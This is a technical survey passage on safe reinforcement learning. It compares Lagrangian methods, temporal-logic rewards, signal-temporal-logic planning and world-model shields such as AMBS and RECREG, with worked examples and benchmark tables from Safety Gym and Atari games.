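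LAMBDA was tested on Safety Gym, a set of six simulated navigation tasks with camera images and a limit of 25 harmful steps per 1,000-step episode. It was the only agent that met the limit on all six. It trained for one or two million steps, while the methods without a model trained for at least ten million. On one task, LAMBDA never learned to push a box to its goal. A version that averaged the five models found policies that were less safe and less rewarding. The limit doesn't restrict the probability of at least one harmful step in an episode, because the upper bound it gives is 25 and a probability can't exceed 1.

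Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, added a cost head and a cost critic to DreamerV3 and compared two ways of using them. One trains a policy on 15-step imagined rollouts with the Lagrangian method, much as LAMBDA does. The other plans before every action:

1. The planner samples many action sequences, some from a bell curve and some from a policy trained only for reward, and imagines the outcome of each.
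2. It scales each sequence's predicted cost up to a full episode and keeps the sequences that come in under the limit. With a limit of 25 per 1,000 steps, a 15-step plan would pass only if its predicted cost were below 0.375.
3. It selects the passing sequences with the highest returns, fits a new bell curve to them and samples again. If too few sequences pass, it selects those with the lowest cost instead.
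4. After several rounds it executes the first action of a sequence from the final curve, and then plans afresh.

A third variant plans in the same way but ranks the passing sequences by return minus $\lambda$ times the long-run cost.

On five camera-based tasks, the trained policy earned about as much reward as LAMBDA with 94.3% less cost. Planning earned more reward when obstacles moved. The trained policy did better at pushing a box, where it learned to wedge the robot's head into a gap. Huang and colleagues describe the cost as nearly zero, but they evaluated each training run on only ten episodes, and even ten harmless episodes would be consistent with a violation probability as high as 26%.

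LAMBDA and SafeDreamer's trained policy update the multiplier using costs from imagined rollouts, so a model that underestimates danger also lowers the penalty for it. The delivery robot's dry-floor model estimated an 18% violation probability as 4.9%, so with a 5% limit the multiplier would fall. SafeDreamer's third variant uses costs from real episodes instead, so its multiplier would keep rising. But a few real episodes reveal little about rare harm. A policy with a 2% violation probability per episode, twice a 1% limit, gets through ten episodes without a violation 82% of the time.

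More recent work applies the same formulation to new kinds of agent. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) again pairs planning with policy training. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses constrained training in imagination for robot policies that follow written instructions, and counts an attempt as a safe success only if the robot finishes the task without a collision. This criterion is closer than a limit of 25 harmful steps to a limit on the probability of violation.

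*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) casts some doubt on the learned multiplier. In its tests, an agent that weighted the model's cost and reward estimates equally incurred less than half the cost of an agent that ignored cost. It also met a tight cost limit that the agent with the learned multiplier missed. The paper concludes that the cost estimates were probably good enough and that the problem was how the weight on cost was set. The tests used only one task per benchmark.

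### Why late harm looks cheap

SafeDreamer calculates long-run cost with the same formula as DreamerV3's return, including the discount factor, and this makes late harm look cheap. Suppose $\gamma=0.997$ and the robot has a choice of two routes. On the first, it has a 10% chance of hitting somebody at step 10. On the second, it has a 30% chance of hitting somebody at step 500. The discounted costs are

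$$0.1\times0.997^{10}\approx0.097\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.3\times0.997^{500}\approx0.067$$

The robot therefore chooses the route that is three times as dangerous. Raising $\lambda$ doesn't help, because $\lambda$ multiplies both costs. A limit on discounted cost has the same flaw. A policy with a 20% chance of hitting somebody on the last step of a 1,000-step episode has a discounted cost of about 0.0099, so it meets a 1% limit.

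RECREG avoids this problem when it trains its backup policy. It uses eventual discounting, which comes from *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (2023) and applies the discount factor only on steps that incur a cost, so the time before a violation makes no difference. In the product, an agent that has violated the requirement stays in an unsafe state and pays 1 at every later step. In an endless run the total is

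$$1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

whether the violation came at step 10 or step 500, and a run without a violation costs nothing. The expected cost is therefore the violation probability times a constant, and Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the policy with the lowest expected cost is also the safest one. When episodes have a fixed length, an early violation would still cost more because it leaves more steps to pay for. The designer can prevent this by ending the episode at the first violation or by charging for it only once.

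One benefit of ordinary discounting is that a critic's errors fade over time. Suppose the robot shuttles between two cells where nothing can go wrong, and the critic starts by giving each cell a risk of 50%. Each update copies one cell's risk to the other. With a discount of 0.997 the estimates shrink towards zero, but without one they stay at 50%. If the risks are stored in a table, the designer can avoid this by setting them all to zero at the start. A neural network's estimates may still drift away from zero during training, and without discounting the update doesn't bring them back.

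### Why rejected actions get zero value

Early in training, RECREG's shield may be inaccurate and let a dangerous shortcut through a few times. If the task policy learned only from the actions the robot carried out, its value estimate for the shortcut could stay high, and the policy would keep proposing the shortcut after the shield had learned to reject it.

The task policy therefore learns its values with a safety-aware Bellman operator. An ordinary Bellman operator sets the value of an action to its expected reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The safety-aware version does this only for actions that the shield accepts. For a product state $x$ and action $a$,

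$$(B_{\text{safe}}Q)(x,a)=\begin{cases}\mathbb E\left[R+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(x',a')\right]&\text{if the risk of }a\text{ is below the threshold}\\[2pt]0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Goodall and Belardinelli prove that repeated updates converge to the best values achievable with accepted actions if $\gamma$ is below 1 and no reward is negative.

The second condition is necessary because zero has to be the worst possible value. Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a charger ten steps away. Driving there safely has a value of about −9.9, while a rejected action has a value of 0, so the robot would prefer actions that the shield rejects. The maximum in the formula also passes the zero back to earlier states, which makes the whole route appear to carry no penalty.

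Adding a constant to every reward can change the task. Adding 1 gives every step a reward of zero, so the robot has no reason to reach the charger, and adding 2 rewards it for staying away. Rewarding arrival works better because the discount makes an earlier arrival worth more. Leaving rejected actions out of the maximum is another solution, but it requires every state to have at least one acceptable action. One of RECREG's test environments, a media-streaming task, produced returns of about −21, so the convergence proof doesn't cover it unless the training code shifts its rewards.

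### Rewards and penalties from an automaton

A designer can also derive the whole reward from the formula, an approach called logically constrained reinforcement learning. *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate, 2023) translates an LTL formula into an automaton for endless traces, which accepts a trace if the automaton keeps returning to certain groups of memory states. For "keep visiting the depot and the charger, and never touch anyone", the robot gets a reward for reaching the depot, but returning there earns nothing until it has visited the charger. Touching anyone puts the automaton in a state from which the robot can earn no more reward.

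Hasanbeig and colleagues prove that the policy with the highest return also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula, provided that the discount factor is close enough to 1. They suggest applying the discount only at rewarded steps, as in eventual discounting. Even then, how close it must be depends on the environment. Suppose one policy always makes 20 rewarded visits and then hits somebody, which violates the formula. Another has a 50% chance of complying forever and otherwise earns nothing, so it earns 50% of the maximum return on average. The first policy earns a share $1-\eta^{20}$ of the maximum, where $\eta$ is the discount factor. With $\eta=0.95$ this is 64%, so the agent prefers the policy that always violates the formula. With $\eta=0.99$ it is 18%, so the agent prefers the other policy. The preference switches at about $\eta=0.966$, a threshold that can't be calculated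 without knowing which policies are possible in the environment.

This reward also gives the robot no credit for parcels unless they appear in the formula, and the highest achievable probability may still be too low. In Goodall and Belardinelli's tests in small environments, this method and the other comparison methods met the safety target less consistently than RECREG.

Deadlines make such rewards harder to learn, because the same action can be right or wrong depending on the time left. *About Time* (2025) adds clocks to reward machines, which are automata that output rewards. Its agents reuse each experience for other clock readings, much as RECREG does for other memory states. In two small grid tasks, this raised returns and shortened episodes.

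Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, separate the goals in a formula from its safety conditions. The automaton tells the agent which goal comes next, and the agent also learns from failed attempts by treating the place it reached as if it had been the goal. For safety, each automaton state has its own condition, and a function $c$ gives the margin by which the agent currently meets it, with negative values for a violation. Instead of adding up costs, the agent learns to predict the smallest margin in the rest of the episode:

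$$Q^c(s,a)=\mathbb E\left[\min_{t\ge0}c(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

It then chooses the action with the highest expected return among those with $Q^c(s,a)>0$. During training, the discount factor for safety rises gradually towards 1. This lets early errors fade, while harm far in the future is discounted only slightly by the end of training.

Manganaris and colleagues tested the method on a simulated point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged robot. When the task was to reach a goal without ever entering a forbidden region, the method succeeded in 100%, 95% and 85% of episodes, while the better of two comparison methods succeeded in 4%, 15% and 9%. When reaching a first goal lifted the restriction, the success rates were 60%, 98% and 88%, and no comparison method exceeded 3%. The spread behind the 60% is consistent with three training runs that always succeeded and two that never did.

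They also replaced the smallest margin with a conventional discounted sum of costs. Across the tasks with safety conditions, the success rate fell from 75.4% to 4.6%, even with the best of four cost limits. This suggests that the sum is much harder to learn from, but success requires both reaching the goals and staying safe, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect on violations.

However, the method doesn't limit the violation probability. If the smallest margin is 0.5 in 90% of episodes and −1 in the rest, the average is 0.35, so the policy passes even though 10% of episodes are unsafe. If the designer instead records only 1 for a safe episode and −1 for an unsafe one, the average is $1-2p$, where $p$ is the violation probability. A threshold of 0 then allows any violation probability below 50%, and a 1% limit requires a threshold of 0.98.

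Randomness also causes an error in the learning rule, which compares the current margin with an average over possible futures. Suppose the margin is 0.2 now and 1 at the next step, and after that it is equally likely to stay at 1 or drop to −0.4. The average at the next step is 0.3, so the rule gives the current state the smaller of the two values, 0.2. The true expected minimum is $0.5\times0.2+0.5\times(-0.4)=-0.1$, so the rule would accept a state that fails the method's own test. Neither problem arises in an environment without randomness.

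All of these methods require the agent to act during training. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues, 2026) instead uses only recorded episodes. The method trains a transformer to continue the recordings and adds a second loss, calculated with an automaton, that falls as the generated traces become more likely to satisfy the formula. In navigation tasks, this improved compliance while returns stayed competitive.

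One of the two types of transformer in their experiments predicts states as well as actions, so it also serves as a world model. This transformer can reduce the second loss by generating safer actions, but also by wrongly predicting that dangerous actions end well. Only the loss on the recorded data penalizes these wrong predictions, and it does so weakly for rare hazards.

### Scoring an imagined plan

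An agent that plans can apply a new requirement without any retraining, as long as it can score imagined futures. The robustness score of signal temporal logic does this. For a simple condition such as "speed is below 0.05", the score is the margin, 0.05 minus the speed. "Not" changes the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger. The temporal operators extend this over time:

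$$\rho_t(\mathbf G\varphi)=\min_{k\ge t}\rho_k(\varphi),\qquad\rho_t(\mathbf F_{[a,b]}\varphi)=\max_{t+a\le k\le t+b}\rho_k(\varphi)$$

A positive score means that the plan satisfies the formula, and a negative one means that it violates it.

Take the earlier rule that the robot must slow to below 0.05 metres per second within 0.4 seconds, here two steps, whenever a person is less than a metre away. "If near, then soon slow" means "not near, or soon slow", so the score at each step is the larger of two margins. The first is the distance minus 1, and the second is the best speed margin at that step or the next two. The world model predicts the following for a five-step plan:

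| Step | Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | Distance minus 1 | Best speed margin | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.15 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.03 | −0.20 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

"Always" uses the lowest score, so the plan's robustness is 0.03. The windows for steps 4 and 5 run past the end of the plan, but further steps could only raise those scores.

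A second plan brakes later. Its speeds are 0.60, 0.50, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10, and the person is 0.8 metres away at step 3. The best speed margin at steps 3 to 5 is −0.05, so the plan breaks the rule and a planner would rank it below the first. The planner could also repair it. The score at step 3 depends on the speed at step 5, and with a differentiable world model the planner can compute how each earlier action affects that speed. A few small changes to those actions, each in the direction that raises the score, make the robot brake sooner.

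The score mixes metres with metres per second, so its size depends on the units chosen, although its sign does not. It also measures the margin in one predicted future, not the probability of meeting the requirement. A plan that clears the limit by 0.03 is safe only if the model's speed prediction is accurate to within 0.03.

Zoellner, Manganaris and Paleja (2026), in *Temporal Logic Guidance for Action-Only Diffusion Policies with World Models*, use robustness to steer a diffusion policy, which produces a sequence of actions by starting from random noise and removing the noise in stages. At each stage, a separate world model predicts where the current actions lead. The method then shifts the actions in the direction that increases robustness:

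$$\mathbf a\leftarrow\text{denoise}(\mathbf a)+\lambda\,\nabla_{\mathbf a}\,\rho(\text{predicted states})+\text{noise}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the guidance. In the test, a simulated robot arm had to drop a can into a box while tilting it by no more than 5 degrees. Over 50 attempts per method, the original policy broke the rule 84% of the time. Sampling several plans and choosing the one with the best robustness reduced this only to 82%, which suggests that upright plans were rare among the samples. With guidance, the arm completed the task every time and broke the rule in 2 attempts (4%), which is consistent with a true rate of about 0.5% to 14%.

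The rule in this test is an invariant, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can handle a deadline. A 15-step plan would be too short to check a requirement to reach a charger within 30 steps, because the plan can end with the charger not yet reached and time remaining. Zoellner and colleagues say the main direction for further work is handling such long requirements. They propose training a model to predict the next automaton state from the current automaton state, the environment state and the general type of behaviour that the policy chooses. Each prediction could then cover much more than a single step.

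### Planning under rules with exceptions

Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, use a logic with permissions, exceptions and duties that follow a violation. A simulated arm pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells to the opposite side. The centre cell is off limits unless a sign is green, and a cube that enters it illegally has to leave. The planner grows a tree of possible pushes in a world model, reads the cube's predicted position from each latent state and checks it against the rules. Waldner and colleagues compared three agents in 400 episodes each:

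| How the agent treats a predicted violation | Goals reached | Episodes that obeyed the centre rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 99.8% | 11% |
| Adds a penalty equal to 0.067 m of distance | 96% | 45% |
| Discards the push | 66% | 66% |

The penalty works like a fixed multiplier, so the planner chooses a plan with one violation whenever it ends more than 0.067 metres (half a cell) closer to the goal than the best legal plan. Discarding illegal pushes improved compliance but did not make it reliable, mainly because of errors in the predicted position, which averaged 0.031 metres and exceeded 0.19 metres (more than a full cell) in 1% of cases. The agent obeyed all the rules in 93% of episodes with perfect perception, compared with 64.7% when it relied on the model. Keeping an extra 0.04 metres away from forbidden cells raised compliance to 88.7%. The agent also reached more goals, because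 the sign freezes a cube that has broken the rules.

The definition of a violation mattered about as much as the model's errors. The table counts a violation when any part of the cube crosses into the centre cell. When Waldner and colleagues rescored the same episodes using only the cube's midpoint, compliance for the agent that discards illegal pushes rose from 66% to 95%.

Each plan covers at most three pushes. Some rules depend on earlier events, such as whether the cube has crossed the centre, but the simulator tracks these and shows the result in the sign's colour, so the planner doesn't need a long memory. None of the rules involves a distant deadline. Looking further ahead would also be slow, since planning already takes 12.5 seconds per push. The legal reasoning adds only 17 milliseconds to each decision.

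### Guarantees for the final policy

The proofs behind these training methods concern the policy after learning has converged. A constrained Markov decision process limits that policy's expected cost. The convergence proofs for logically constrained reinforcement learning and Automaton Constrained Q-Learning assume finitely many states and unlimited experience. Hasanbeig and colleagues acknowledge that such guarantees are not well developed for neural networks. When agents train in imagination, the cost limit applies directly to the model's predictions.

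None of this restricts what happens during learning. Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, point out that adding a temporal requirement to the reward gives no assurance early in training, because the agent learns about violations by committing them. With a world model, many of these violations can occur in imagined rollouts instead, but the model's cost head still needs real examples of harm. LAMBDA met its limits only at the end of training, and its average cost per training step was similar to that of the model-free methods. Even an agent that exactly met the Safety Gym limit from the first episode would take 25,000 harmful steps in a million.

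Yüksel and colleagues instead correct each action before the robot carries it out, so that every training episode meets the requirement. This requires knowing something about the dynamics in advance. Their robot can move in any direction up to a known top speed, and the disturbances that push it off course have a known maximum.

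## Overriding risky actions by looking ahead in the model

Like Yüksel and colleagues' method, the first shields for reinforcement learning relied on dynamics written down beforehand. Later versions replaced these with a simulator, then with a learned world model.

### From known models to learned ones

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield before training starts. As Goodall and Belardinelli describe the method, the designer supplies an automaton for the safety requirement and an abstraction, which is a simplified model of the dynamics that matter for safety. A program combines them into a game in which the agent picks actions and the environment gives the worst response that the abstraction allows. Solving the game gives the states from which the agent can avoid a violation forever, and the shield permits only actions that keep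 the agent in those states. It can remove unsafe actions before the agent chooses or reject them afterwards. If the abstraction is right, the agent never violates the requirement, even in training, and the shield interferes no more than necessary.

Planning for the worst case can be very restrictive. The delivery robot has to stop within two steps of a warning, and its brakes fail 10% of the time, but in the game the environment can make them fail every time. Whenever the robot is moving, the environment can win by flashing the warning light and making the brakes fail twice in a row, so the shield would never let the robot move. Later shields tolerate a small probability of violation, but many still need the true transition probabilities.

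Look-ahead shielding saves computation by checking only the futures that the agent can reach from its current state. Bounded prescience shielding, which Giacobbe and colleagues developed for Atari games in 2021, does this with a simulator of the game. In the worst case, it has to try every action sequence. An Atari controller has 18 actions, so there are about 1.9 million possible sequences of five steps and about 7 billion billion of 15 steps. Bounded prescience shielding looks only five steps ahead, and Goodall and Belardinelli considered even that too slow to use during training.

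An agent with a short horizon misses dangers that are already unavoidable. Goodall and Belardinelli illustrate this with a robot that looks two squares ahead in a factory. It detects a vat of acid and turns away, but then steps onto a conveyor belt that carries it into another vat further on.

Latent shielding (He et al., 2022) simulates rollouts 15 steps ahead in a world model. It follows the agent's own policy instead of trying every action, so it needs little enough computation to run during training. AMBS builds on this method by adding a safety critic, which extends the horizon to 30 steps.

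### The AMBS loop

AMBS goes through the same cycle at every step of an episode:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The world model imagines 512 rollouts of 15 steps from the current latent state. Each one starts with the proposed action and then follows the task policy.
3. The program scores each rollout with the cost head and the safety critic, and counts the failures.
4. If at most five of the 512 rollouts fail, the agent executes the action. Otherwise the backup policy chooses an action instead.
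5. The agent stores the result for further training, and the task policy proposes its next action.

The backup policy also learns from imagined rollouts, but it minimises discounted cost and ignores reward. A designer who already has a reliable fallback, such as braking a car, can use that instead.

AMBS checks the task policy's action but not the backup policy's, so it can replace an action that looks dangerous with one that is no safer. This matters most early in training, when the world model, cost head, critics and backup policy are still poor. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that AMBS offers few guarantees at that stage. They suggest starting from recorded data, but did not test this.

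### Five Atari games

Goodall and Belardinelli compared AMBS with plain DreamerV3, with a DreamerV3 agent that used a Lagrangian penalty, and with two agents that have no world model, IQN and Rainbow. Each agent played each game for 10 million interactions, in a single training run. The table gives the total number of violations during training:

| Game | What the agent must avoid | DreamerV3 | AMBS | Lagrangian | IQN | Rainbow |
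|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Assault* | Getting hit, overheating | 18,745 | 12,638 | 16,802 | 24,462 | 24,019 |
| *Double Dunk* | Going out of bounds, shooting before clearing the ball | 877,499 | 66,248 | 359,018 | 188,363 | Did not converge |
| *Enduro* | Crashing the car | 167,933 | 132,147 | 174,217 | 129,012 | 108,000 |
| *Kung Fu Master* | Losing energy or a life | 427,476 | 10,936 | 567,559 | 284,909 | 612,762 |
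| *Seaquest* | Surfacing without a diver, getting hit, running out of oxygen | 73,641 | 40,147 | 64,679 | 53,516 | 67,101 |

AMBS had fewer violations than DreamerV3 in all five games. With one run per agent, how much these numbers vary by chance is unknown. Chance probably doesn't explain the results in *Kung Fu Master* and *Double Dunk*, where violations fell by factors of 39 and 13, but it could explain the 21% drop in *Enduro*.

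Both agents without a world model did better than AMBS in *Enduro*. Goodall and Belardinelli have no firm explanation, but suggest that DreamerV3 may be less suited to the game. AMBS averaged 1.3 violations per 100 steps, or 0.4 per 30-step window. Its shield was supposed to keep the chance of a violation within 30 steps below 10%. One crash may count as several violations, and the average includes early training, so these figures don't establish whether the finished shield met its limit.

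The Lagrangian agent is a weak comparison. Each violation incurred a cost of 10, and the agent had to keep its expected discounted cost below about 9. With a discount factor of 0.997, an agent reaches that limit if it violates the rule on about 0.27% of steps. In *Assault* the Lagrangian agent's rate was 0.17%, so on average the constraint did not push it to be more careful. In the other games its rate over all of training was between 2 and 21 times what the limit allows. Its penalty weight started at one millionth and may have risen too slowly. Goodall and Belardinelli themselves suggest that the method is sensitive to tuning. AMBS beat this particular agent, but that is little evidence about Lagrangian methods in general.

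AMBS also matched or beat DreamerV3's best episode score in four games and fell two points short in *Enduro*. The largest gap was in *Seaquest*, where AMBS scored 145,550 and DreamerV3 4,860. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute such gains to reward and safety favoring the same behavior in these games, which they note won't always be the case. The best episode of a single run is a very noisy measure. When they ran both agents five times on *Seaquest* for a later paper, with a similar safety rule, AMBS averaged 2,350 points and DreamerV3 2,440.

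### When two policies fight for control

Reward and safety conflict more often in Safety Gym, where a robot with a camera drives to a series of goals in an area dotted with hazards. Goodall and Belardinelli found in 2024 that returns varied widely with plain AMBS on these tasks. They attribute this to conflict between the task policy and the backup policy. If the shortest path to the goal crosses a hazard, the task policy steers towards the hazard, the shield rejects the action, and the backup policy brakes. At the next step the task policy steers towards the hazard again, so the robot gets stuck in front of it even though it could easily drive around.

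More training alone doesn't solve this. The task policy learns from imagined rollouts in which its actions always take effect, because the shield operates only in the real environment. In these rollouts, the robot crosses the hazard and collects its reward, so training keeps reinforcing the shortcut.

The remedy is to give the task policy some information about safety. Policy-gradient training makes an action more or less likely according to the return $G_t$ that follows it:

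$$\nabla J=\mathbb E\left[\sum_t G_t\,\nabla\log\pi_{\text{task}}(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

Goodall and Belardinelli tested three replacements for $G_t$. In each of them, $G^C_t$ is the discounted cost that follows the action and $\alpha$ is a fixed weight:

- The penalty critic uses $G_t-\alpha G^C_t$. This resembles the Lagrangian method, except that the weight never changes.
- The probabilistic logic gradient uses $e^{\delta_t}G_t-\alpha G^C_t$. The factor $e^{\delta_t}$ shrinks the reward for actions that make it harder for the backup policy to stay safe.
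- Counter-example guided optimisation uses $(1-W_t)G_t-\alpha G^C_t$. The weight $W_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the predicted cost of the rollout, so dangerous rollouts earn less credit for their reward.

Both of the more elaborate methods behave differently than their descriptions suggest. The factor $e^{\delta_t}$ is meant to represent the backup policy's chance of staying safe after the action divided by its chance before it. If an action lowers that chance from 100% to 90%, the ratio is 0.9. But the formula uses expected costs, so a 10% chance of a violation that costs 10 gives $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37. The formula therefore penalises moderate risks much more heavily than the ratio would.

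Counter-example guided optimisation is meant to reduce the reward of violating rollouts to zero. It calculates $W_t$ with a sigmoid, a smooth step from 0 to 1, and the published settings make this step very gradual. Over 15 imagined steps, a rollout keeps 72% of its reward with no violations, 49% with one harmful step, and 2% with about five. The method therefore discourages staying in a hazard much more than brief contact with it.

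Goodall and Belardinelli trained each version five times on three tasks, for 1 million steps, or 1.5 million on the task with vases. The table gives the average return and the total number of violations during training:

| Task | AMBS, penalty critic | AMBS, probabilistic logic | AMBS, counter-examples | Lagrangian, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot, hazards | 17.3; 9,354 | 17.8; 13,937 | 18.2; 10,766 | 19.2; 24,996 |
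| Simple robot, hazards and vases | 10.6; 29,720 | 10.3; 30,673 | 9.2; 30,839 | 15.8; 52,157 |
| Car, hazards | 8.9; 11,423 | 5.9; 13,236 | 6.0; 14,500 | 11.2; 28,639 |

The shielded agents had 41% to 63% fewer violations than the Lagrangian agent but earned less reward. Even the shielded agent with the fewest violations, 9,354, averaged more than nine harmful steps per 1,000-step episode, so these agents were far above a 1% chance of any harm.

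The penalty critic had the fewest violations on all three tasks, but Goodall and Belardinelli report that it appeared to diverge in longer training. After 10 million steps on the first task, its average return was 16.6, compared with 19.5 for the probabilistic logic gradient and 18.7 for counter-example guided optimisation, although the confidence intervals for these returns overlap.

None of the comparison agents used the same fixed penalty without a shield, so part of the reduction in violations may come from the penalty rather than from overriding actions.

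### Could the backup policy still recover?

AMBS evaluates an action by what would happen if the task policy kept control afterwards. Many of the violations AMBS predicts would never occur, because the shield would take control away from the task policy first. RECREG instead assumes that the backup policy takes over right after the proposed action, and rejects the action only if the backup policy would then be too likely to break the requirement.

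Suppose the delivery robot moves one metre per step towards a person 20 metres away. Its task policy would drive straight on, and its backup policy can reliably stop the robot within three metres. AMBS looks 30 steps ahead, predicts a collision in nearly every rollout and immediately hands control to the backup policy. RECREG simulates one more metre of driving followed by braking, finds no collision and accepts the action. It keeps accepting the task policy's actions until the robot is about four metres from the person. The task policy may turn aside before then, in which case the shield never has to act.

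If the estimate is right, accepting an action also guarantees that the backup policy can still keep the risk low at the next step, whatever the task policy proposes then. AMBS doesn't guarantee this for the actions it accepts, because it never checks what the backup policy could do.

An earlier method, Recovery RL, also has a backup policy, but it estimates risk under the mixture of both policies that will control the agent. Goodall and Belardinelli argue that this can make the shield too strict. If the task policy tends to take risks later, the estimated risk of current actions rises, even when the backup policy could still recover from them.

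Waiting to intervene leaves less room for error. Suppose the robot has three steps to stop after a warning and considers driving for one of them. It would then have two attempts at braking. The chance that both fail is 1%, but the model that learned mostly on dry floors estimates it at 0.25%. With a limit of 0.5%, the shield would accept an action that it should reject. A shield that intervenes earlier would leave the robot an extra attempt.

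The deep-learning version of RECREG makes this check with DreamerV3. It samples 512 rollouts and hands over control if more than 1% contain a violation, so at most five may fail, as in AMBS. The rollouts last 30 steps, or 50 for the *Seaquest* deadline, because a submarine that picks up a diver now can't miss a 30-step deadline within the first 30 steps. The same 1% limit applies at every step, so the agent could use it up repeatedly, and RECREG's guarantee for whole episodes doesn't cover these experiments.

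### RECREG on *Seaquest* and Safety Gym

Goodall and Belardinelli tested RECREG on the two *Seaquest* rules from earlier, the one about surfacing only with a diver (the surfacing rule) and the one with the 30-step deadline. The results are averages over five training runs:

| | Surfacing rule: return | Surfacing rule: violations per 10,000 steps | Deadline rule: return | Deadline rule: violations per 10,000 steps |
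|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 2,440 | 5.3 | 2,440 | 17.9 |
| Lagrangian | 706 | 9.8 | 580 | 1.9 |
| AMBS | 2,350 | 4.2 | 2,480 | 2.0 |
| RECREG | 3,140 | 4.4 | 2,700 | 2.5 |

RECREG earned the most on both rules, and AMBS had slightly fewer violations. The gaps in violations between the two shields are less than one standard error, as is the gap in returns on the deadline rule, so these differences are too small to mean much. RECREG's lead of 790 points on the surfacing rule is about 1.7 standard errors, suggestive but not conclusive. The clearest result is that both shields cut violations of the deadline rule to about a seventh or less of DreamerV3's rate without reducing returns.

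The Lagrangian agent had the fewest violations of the deadline rule, but its return was less than a quarter of DreamerV3's. One possible reason is vacuous satisfaction, since an agent that seldom picks up divers rarely has a deadline to miss. Goodall and Belardinelli don't report how many divers each agent collected, so their results can't confirm this. Two Lagrangian and constrained-optimisation methods without a world model did far worse, with returns below 550 and between 17 and 26 violations per 10,000 steps.

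A low violation rate per step can still mean several violations per episode. With RECREG, the agent violates the deadline rule about once every 4,000 steps, and a *Seaquest* episode can last up to 27,000 steps.

In Safety Gym the two shields again performed alike. The table gives the average return and the number of violations per 1,000 steps, which is the length of one episode:

| | Simple robot, hazards | Simple robot, hazards and vases | Car, hazards |
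|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 22.2; 56 | 20.6; 188 | 17.4; 84 |
| Lagrangian | 19.1; 11 | 12.7; 34 | 11.2; 44 |
| AMBS | 16.7; 3.8 | 6.4; 12.6 | 7.3; 5.5 |
| RECREG | 17.3; 5.0 | 7.9; 21.3 | 7.6; 3.7 |

RECREG had slightly higher returns than AMBS on every task. It also had slightly more violations, except on the car task, where it had fewer, although Goodall and Belardinelli write that it had more "across the board". These differences are all smaller than the variation between training runs. Both shields had fewer violations than the Lagrangian agent on every task, but lower returns. On the task with vases, their returns were only about a third of DreamerV3's.

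RECREG intervenes later than AMBS, so it should have earned clearly more reward, but it didn't, and the reason is unclear. One possible explanation is that the task policy and the shield still conflict. In small environments, RECREG's task policy learns that rejected actions have zero value. The published deep-learning algorithm omits this correction and trains the task policy on reward alone, so the policy may keep steering toward hazards that the shield blocks. Adding the correction, or one of the penalties from 2024, could test this explanation.

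There is also a slip in the rule for the second task, which the RECREG paper prints as

$$\mathbf G\,\neg(\text{hazard}\wedge\text{vase})$$

This formula, read literally, forbids only being in a hazard and touching a vase at the same time. The intended rule is $\mathbf G(\neg\text{hazard}\wedge\neg\text{vase})$, which matches the version in the 2024 paper. DreamerV3's 188 violations per 1,000 steps suggest that the experiments used the intended rule, since the two events are unlikely to coincide that often.

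### What the look-ahead costs

Training with AMBS or RECREG takes roughly twice as long as training DreamerV3 alone. For *Seaquest*, Goodall and Belardinelli report training times of between 8 hours and a day per run. The extra time comes largely from the rollouts. A 15-step check with 512 rollouts requires 7,680 model predictions for every action, and RECREG's 50-step check requires 25,600. A graphics processor can run the rollouts in parallel but must compute each rollout's steps in order, so a longer horizon delays every decision.

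A shielded agent has to keep the model after training and finish the check before each action, while a policy trained with a penalty doesn't need this check. A robot that makes 50 decisions a second has 20 milliseconds for it. Goodall and Belardinelli give training times but not the delay per action, so a designer would have to measure that delay on the robot's hardware.

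## Dividing an episode's permitted risk among its steps

A shield checks one action at a time, but the safety requirement applies to the whole episode. If each step has an independent 1% chance of harm, every step meets a 1% limit, but only about one in 23,000 episodes of 1,000 steps ends without harm. The designer therefore needs a risk budget, which is the total violation probability permitted over an episode, and a rule for dividing it among the steps.

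### Step limits that add up to the episode's limit

For each step $t$, RECREG sets a limit $\epsilon_t$ on the probability of a violation if the backup policy takes over after the proposed action. According to a theorem by Goodall and Belardinelli, the violation probability of the whole episode stays within $\epsilon$ if the step limits sum to at most $\epsilon$ and the backup policy, acting alone from the start, has a violation probability below $\epsilon$. The theorem holds for any task policy, even an untrained or unsafe one.

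The reasoning follows one number through the episode: the backup policy's violation probability from the current state, which is 1 once a violation has happened. When the shield accepts an action, the expected value of this number at the next step is below $\epsilon_t$. When the backup policy acts, the expected value stays the same. Each step can therefore raise the expected value by at most $\epsilon_t$, and so

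$$\Pr(\text{violation})\le V_0+\sum_t\epsilon_t$$

where $V_0$ is the backup policy's violation probability at the start.

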